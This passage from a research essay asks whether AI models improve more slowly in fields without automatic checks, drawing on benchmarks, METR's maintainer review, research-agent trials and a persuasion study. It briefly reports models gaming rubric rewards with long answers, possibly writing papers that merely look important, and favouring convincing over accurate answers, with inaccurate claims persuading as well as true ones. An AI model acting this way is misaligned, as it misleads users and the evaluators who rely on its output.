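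Agreement between judges also has a limit. The panel agreed with human graders on medical and scientific criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other. GPT-5 disagreed with the panel only slightly less often than GPT-OSS-120B did. Some of the remaining disagreement may be over cases where experts would disagree too, and a more accurate judge can't settle those.

Better judges also don't fix incomplete rubrics, although better models may write better rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, and the other five models' rubrics led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. When o3-mini had reference answers to work from, the score from its rubrics rose from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than switching from o3-mini to GPT-4o gave.

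This evidence suggests that judges are improving fast enough to make rubrics useful for training models well behind the leaders. It doesn't show that judges can keep up with a leading model through long training, because none of these experiments tested one.

### Methods that developers haven't published

Leading companies may already have better methods than the ones in these papers. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. AlphaProof had needed Lean to check its work the year before, but OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, and three former medallists graded them.

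OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that olympiad proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had developed new, general techniques that made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. Google DeepMind reached the same score with a version of Gemini, whose answers were marked by the olympiad's own graders. The company also credited new reinforcement learning techniques.

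The results are good evidence that models can learn to write long proofs without using a formal checker during the test. OpenAI released its model's proofs, but the announcement didn't explain the training method or compare it with ordinary RLVR. Most of that year's problems asked for a particular number or set of numbers, which a program can check. Practice on similar problems with answer keys could therefore have contributed to the results, even though the marks depended on the proofs.

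Proofs are also an unusually favourable case for a method without automatic checks. They take experts time to read, but mathematicians nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof is correct, so a model judge trained on expert marks would have a clear standard to learn. Medicine often lacks such a standard, so a technique that works for proofs may work less well there. To support the broader claim, OpenAI would have to show that the technique also improves answers in a field like medicine, as graded by experts whose judgments were not used in training.

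## Whether fields without automatic checks progress more slowly

If the speed of progress depends on automatic checks, models should have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at medicine, persuasion or research. Testing this requires repeated scores on the same scale, which are easiest to get in fields that already have automatic checks.

### Scores from both kinds of field

Scores on checkable tasks have risen fast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set. Another test, CORE-Bench, measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), scores rose from about 20% in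 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives the later score as 95.5%.

Several open-ended fields have moved quickly too. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, and people who work in each occupation compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Six months later, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. In 2025, OpenAI also reported HealthBench scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3.

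Anthropic tracks coding sessions by its own staff. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Persuasion and original research have no earlier scores on the same scale. Their results in the table come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Creative writing is even harder to track because leaderboards usually rank models by which of two pieces a reader or a model judge prefers. These rankings show that one model beats another but not how good either is.

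| Field | Kind of check | Who judged | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Stored answers | A program | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Software (SWE-bench Pro) | Tests | A program | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
| Reproducing published results (CORE-Bench) | Known results | A program | About 20% (2024) | 95.5% (fifteen months later) |
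| Professional work (GDPval) | Comparison with an expert's work | People in the same occupation | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | Doctors' criteria | A model | 16% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 60% (o3, 2025) |
| Open-ended coding at Anthropic | Whether the user had to correct the model | Claude | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Persuasion | Change in opinion | The people being persuaded | Early systems level with people on average | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters (2026) |
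| Original AI research | Conference-style review | Authors of the original papers | None | 2 and 1 out of 6 (2026) |
| Creative writing | Preference between two pieces | Readers or a model | No fixed scale | No fixed scale |

Professional work gained 35 points in six months, and SWE-bench Pro gained 57 in eight. These numbers look similar, but a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula that shows why. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

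P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and a model's ability rises from −1 to +1. On questions of difficulty 0, its score rises from 27% to 73%. On questions of difficulty 4, the same improvement raises it from 0.7% to 4.7%. A field can therefore look stagnant because its test is hard, or fast because its test happens to suit the current models.

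### Which measures sped up

A fairer method is to compare each field with its own past. If training on checkable tasks drives progress, checkable fields should have started improving faster when developers began such training at large scale in 2024.

Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and tested how well they predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the general index, Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared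 with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted it best.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that fields where work is harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration, but none of its four measures covers such a field, so its analysis can't test this. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration even though a program scores it too, which is awkward for the theory. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on its format, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That explanation concerns what developers chose to train for, since an automatic check was available. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

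Even the clear acceleration has several possible causes. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out long reasoning and spending more computing power on each answer.

HealthBench roughly measures progress in an open-ended field over the same period. The score rose 16 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then 28 points from GPT-4o to o3, a reasoning model. So medical answers also seem to have improved faster with reasoning models. But three scores are weak evidence of a trend, and HealthBench's rubrics reward long answers that cover many points, which reasoning models may simply be better at producing.

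### The same code before two judges

Comparisons between fields would be easier to interpret if only the check differed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes close to changing only the check. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 code changes that five models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

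They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected code broke project conventions or was too wordy, and some of it didn't fix the problem. The tests made few mistakes in the other direction. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a good one for only one of them. (OpenAI's audit found far more good solutions that failed, but it examined problems that its model had found hard.)

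This is strong evidence that models are worse at the part of software work that tests don't cover. The evidence that they improve at it more slowly is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

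The reasons for rejection also show progress that the tests did not detect. Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in many cases where the earlier model's code was broken, its code worked and was rejected for poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in style.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is the newest model in METR's study, and more recent ones might do better. Anthropic reports that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all of them agreed. The models in the study also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after criticism. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

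### Two rejected papers

Original research is harder to check automatically. To test agents on it, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate allowance for experiments on GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

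The agents handled the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tested a handful of possible signals, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no useful signal existed. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had access to AI reviewers, but their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

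When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures. The agent spent all its money in two days, mainly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Anthropic describes an open-ended project that went much better, in which its agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the winning method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

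The agents did far better on the project where they had a number to raise, which fits the theory well. But on that project they also had a larger budget and a different problem, so the number may not explain all of the difference.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The larger problem is that the study measured quality only once, so it shows that agents were poor at this work in mid-2026 but not how quickly they were improving.

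Some of the agents' failures had nothing to do with missing checks. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which a program could have detected. The agents could look up their remaining time and money whenever they wanted but still managed both badly. Forgetting instructions seems to be a separate problem on projects that last several days.

The closest thing to an earlier score comes from *PaperBench* (2025), in which a model judge used a rubric to grade attempts to replicate AI papers. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Replicating a paper doesn't require a new idea, so these scores and the two rejected papers don't form a trend.

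### Improvement below the pass mark

A field can also appear to make no progress because nobody measures partial success. The LessWrong post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests this on an experiment from a 2018 paper about AI debate. In the experiment, a small network must identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two players choose which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

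The author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write the code, gave each three attempts, and marked the results against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, though someone who checked only whether the code worked would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden leap. Some of the late failures came from tiny mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player help its opponent.

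Such leaps are likely because small gains in accuracy on each requirement multiply, as they do across the steps of a long solution. A model that independently meets each requirement 80% of the time meets all 14 about 4% of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 95% raises the rate for all 14 to 49%.

Research agents could be in the same position now, getting better at judging evidence while still producing papers that reviewers reject. The example doesn't show that they are, because it covers only one task, and the author could write the 14 requirements only because the correct experiment was already known. Later models may also have seen other people's code for that experiment. An original research question has no such list of requirements, but reviewers could score individual parts of the work, such as the choice of data, and see whether those scores rise.

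*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* also argues that a task can look uncheckable because the models are too weak. The earliest attempts were so bad that a verifier could hardly have distinguished between them. Once models could write partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones.

### Better than debate champions

Persuasion is the best counterexample to the prediction that fields without automatic checks progress more slowly. No program can tell whether an argument will change somebody's mind, yet models now persuade people better than experts do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match the rhetoric of professional debaters.

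The four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or a model who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

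Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, participants were invited to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the models' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence could no longer be detected.

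A model can surpass experts in a field without automatic checks, at least when knowledge and speed matter a lot, because it learns facts in pre-training and runs on fast computers. These advantages would help less in a field where success depends on making one good decision after long thought.

Persuasion may not have lacked a learning signal, because developers have long trained models on human preferences, which can reward an answer for being convincing. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Ord complains that models give answers their users will find convincing, when he would rather have the facts and the weak points of the argument.

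### Whether everything follows one curve

Anthropic makes the broadest claim against the prediction. It says that every capability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

Part of the evidence is Claude's rising success on open-ended coding. Another part is a test of research decisions, for which Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

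The test uses only moments when the researcher chose badly, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between models is more informative, since they were all tested on the same decisions. But Claude judged both this test and the coding sessions, and the mix of work in the sessions can change from month to month. Rises of 13 points in five months on one test and 50 points in six months on another also don't establish that the two abilities follow the same curve.

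Ord makes the main challenge to this view in his interview with Wiblin, although he doesn't answer Anthropic's sentence directly. He argues that models have become better at avoiding mistakes a reader can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. A model judge could miss that as easily as a person does. He also distinguishes two kinds of progress in AI research. Current models may be able to do hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping what works. But he thinks they haven't yet shown they can produce the rare creative ideas that the other kind depends on. As an example, he says models can prove a given mathematical statement, but nobody could have asked how much information a noisy channel can carry before Claude Shannon invented information theory.

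Anthropic partly agrees. It says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, and that today's training methods might never close the gap. But it thinks this matters less than critics suppose, because ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic and its critics therefore disagree about what research involves as well as what models can do.

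### Why the fields are so hard to compare

Progress is easier to measure in checkable fields. A program can grade a new model on thousands of mathematics problems overnight, whereas Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on a question, and could manage only two papers. Wiblin counts the gap between clean tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. He notes that the best attempts to measure it include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. These experiments give some indication of what a model can do now, but they are too few and too varied to show a rate of improvement.

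Developers also put their effort where results are easy to check. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the AI industry as having moved in recent years from a search for general intelligence to a narrower pursuit of coding and AI research. If mathematics and code improve fastest, the reason could be better checks or more money and attention. These explanations are hard to separate because good checks attract money, but they lead to different forecasts. A neglected field should catch up once a developer decides to work on it, while one held back by the lack of an automatic check should stay behind however much a developer spends.

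Even if all fields received equal effort, they would differ in other ways. Programmers publish much more of their work than lawyers do. A medical answer may take a paragraph, while a research project takes months and gives a model many more chances to go wrong. Fields also differ in how long feedback takes. A simple comparison of mathematics with research can't separate the effect of checking from the effects of these other differences.

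METR's design avoids most of these problems because it applies both tests and maintainer review to the same code. Repeating the study every six months with new models would show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is growing. The existing study is too small to tell, since it covers five models released over little more than a year.

### Whether research judgement will lag

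Forecasters care more about research than about most fields where AI progresses slowly, because AI that could do AI research would speed up everything else. The argument that AI will lag at research is that an idea's importance can take years to become clear. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a version of this argument in which model judges, human preferences and simulated research are poor substitutes for waiting to see which ideas matter, so a model couldn't get enough practice at choosing them.

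Peer review would be a noisy reward. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and around half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A model trained to please reviewers might also learn to write papers that look important, much as models trained with rubrics learned to write long answers.

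But research judgement is a collection of skills, and feedback on many of them comes quickly. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment is large enough to settle a question, when to abandon an approach, and which criticism to take seriously. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got these decisions wrong, and the expert reviewers saw the mistakes as soon as they read the papers. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. If they can also recognise good work, a developer could use their verdicts as a reward. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer who rejects everything would have been right both times.

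AI research also gets faster feedback than medicine or social policy. Many ideas for improving a model can be tried on a small one within hours, and the loss or the test score shows whether they worked. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Delayed feedback can't hold back work of this kind. It is a bigger problem when choosing a research programme whose value appears only at full scale or after other researchers have built on it.

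Old research could supply some of the missing feedback, because researchers already know which ideas from 2015, for example, turned out to matter. A model could practise by predicting which ones would. But it has probably learned the answers in pre-training, so it might recall famous papers without getting better at spotting important new ones. To avoid this, a developer would have to use a model trained only on text from before the outcome was known, which leaves much less text to train on.

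Some judgement may depend on experience that isn't in any archive. Ord gives Wiblin the example of a chief executive who has lived through business cycles and watched competitors fail. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system might start out like an exceptionally bright graduate and need six months to twenty years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten this time by pooling what they learn at work, but they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet.
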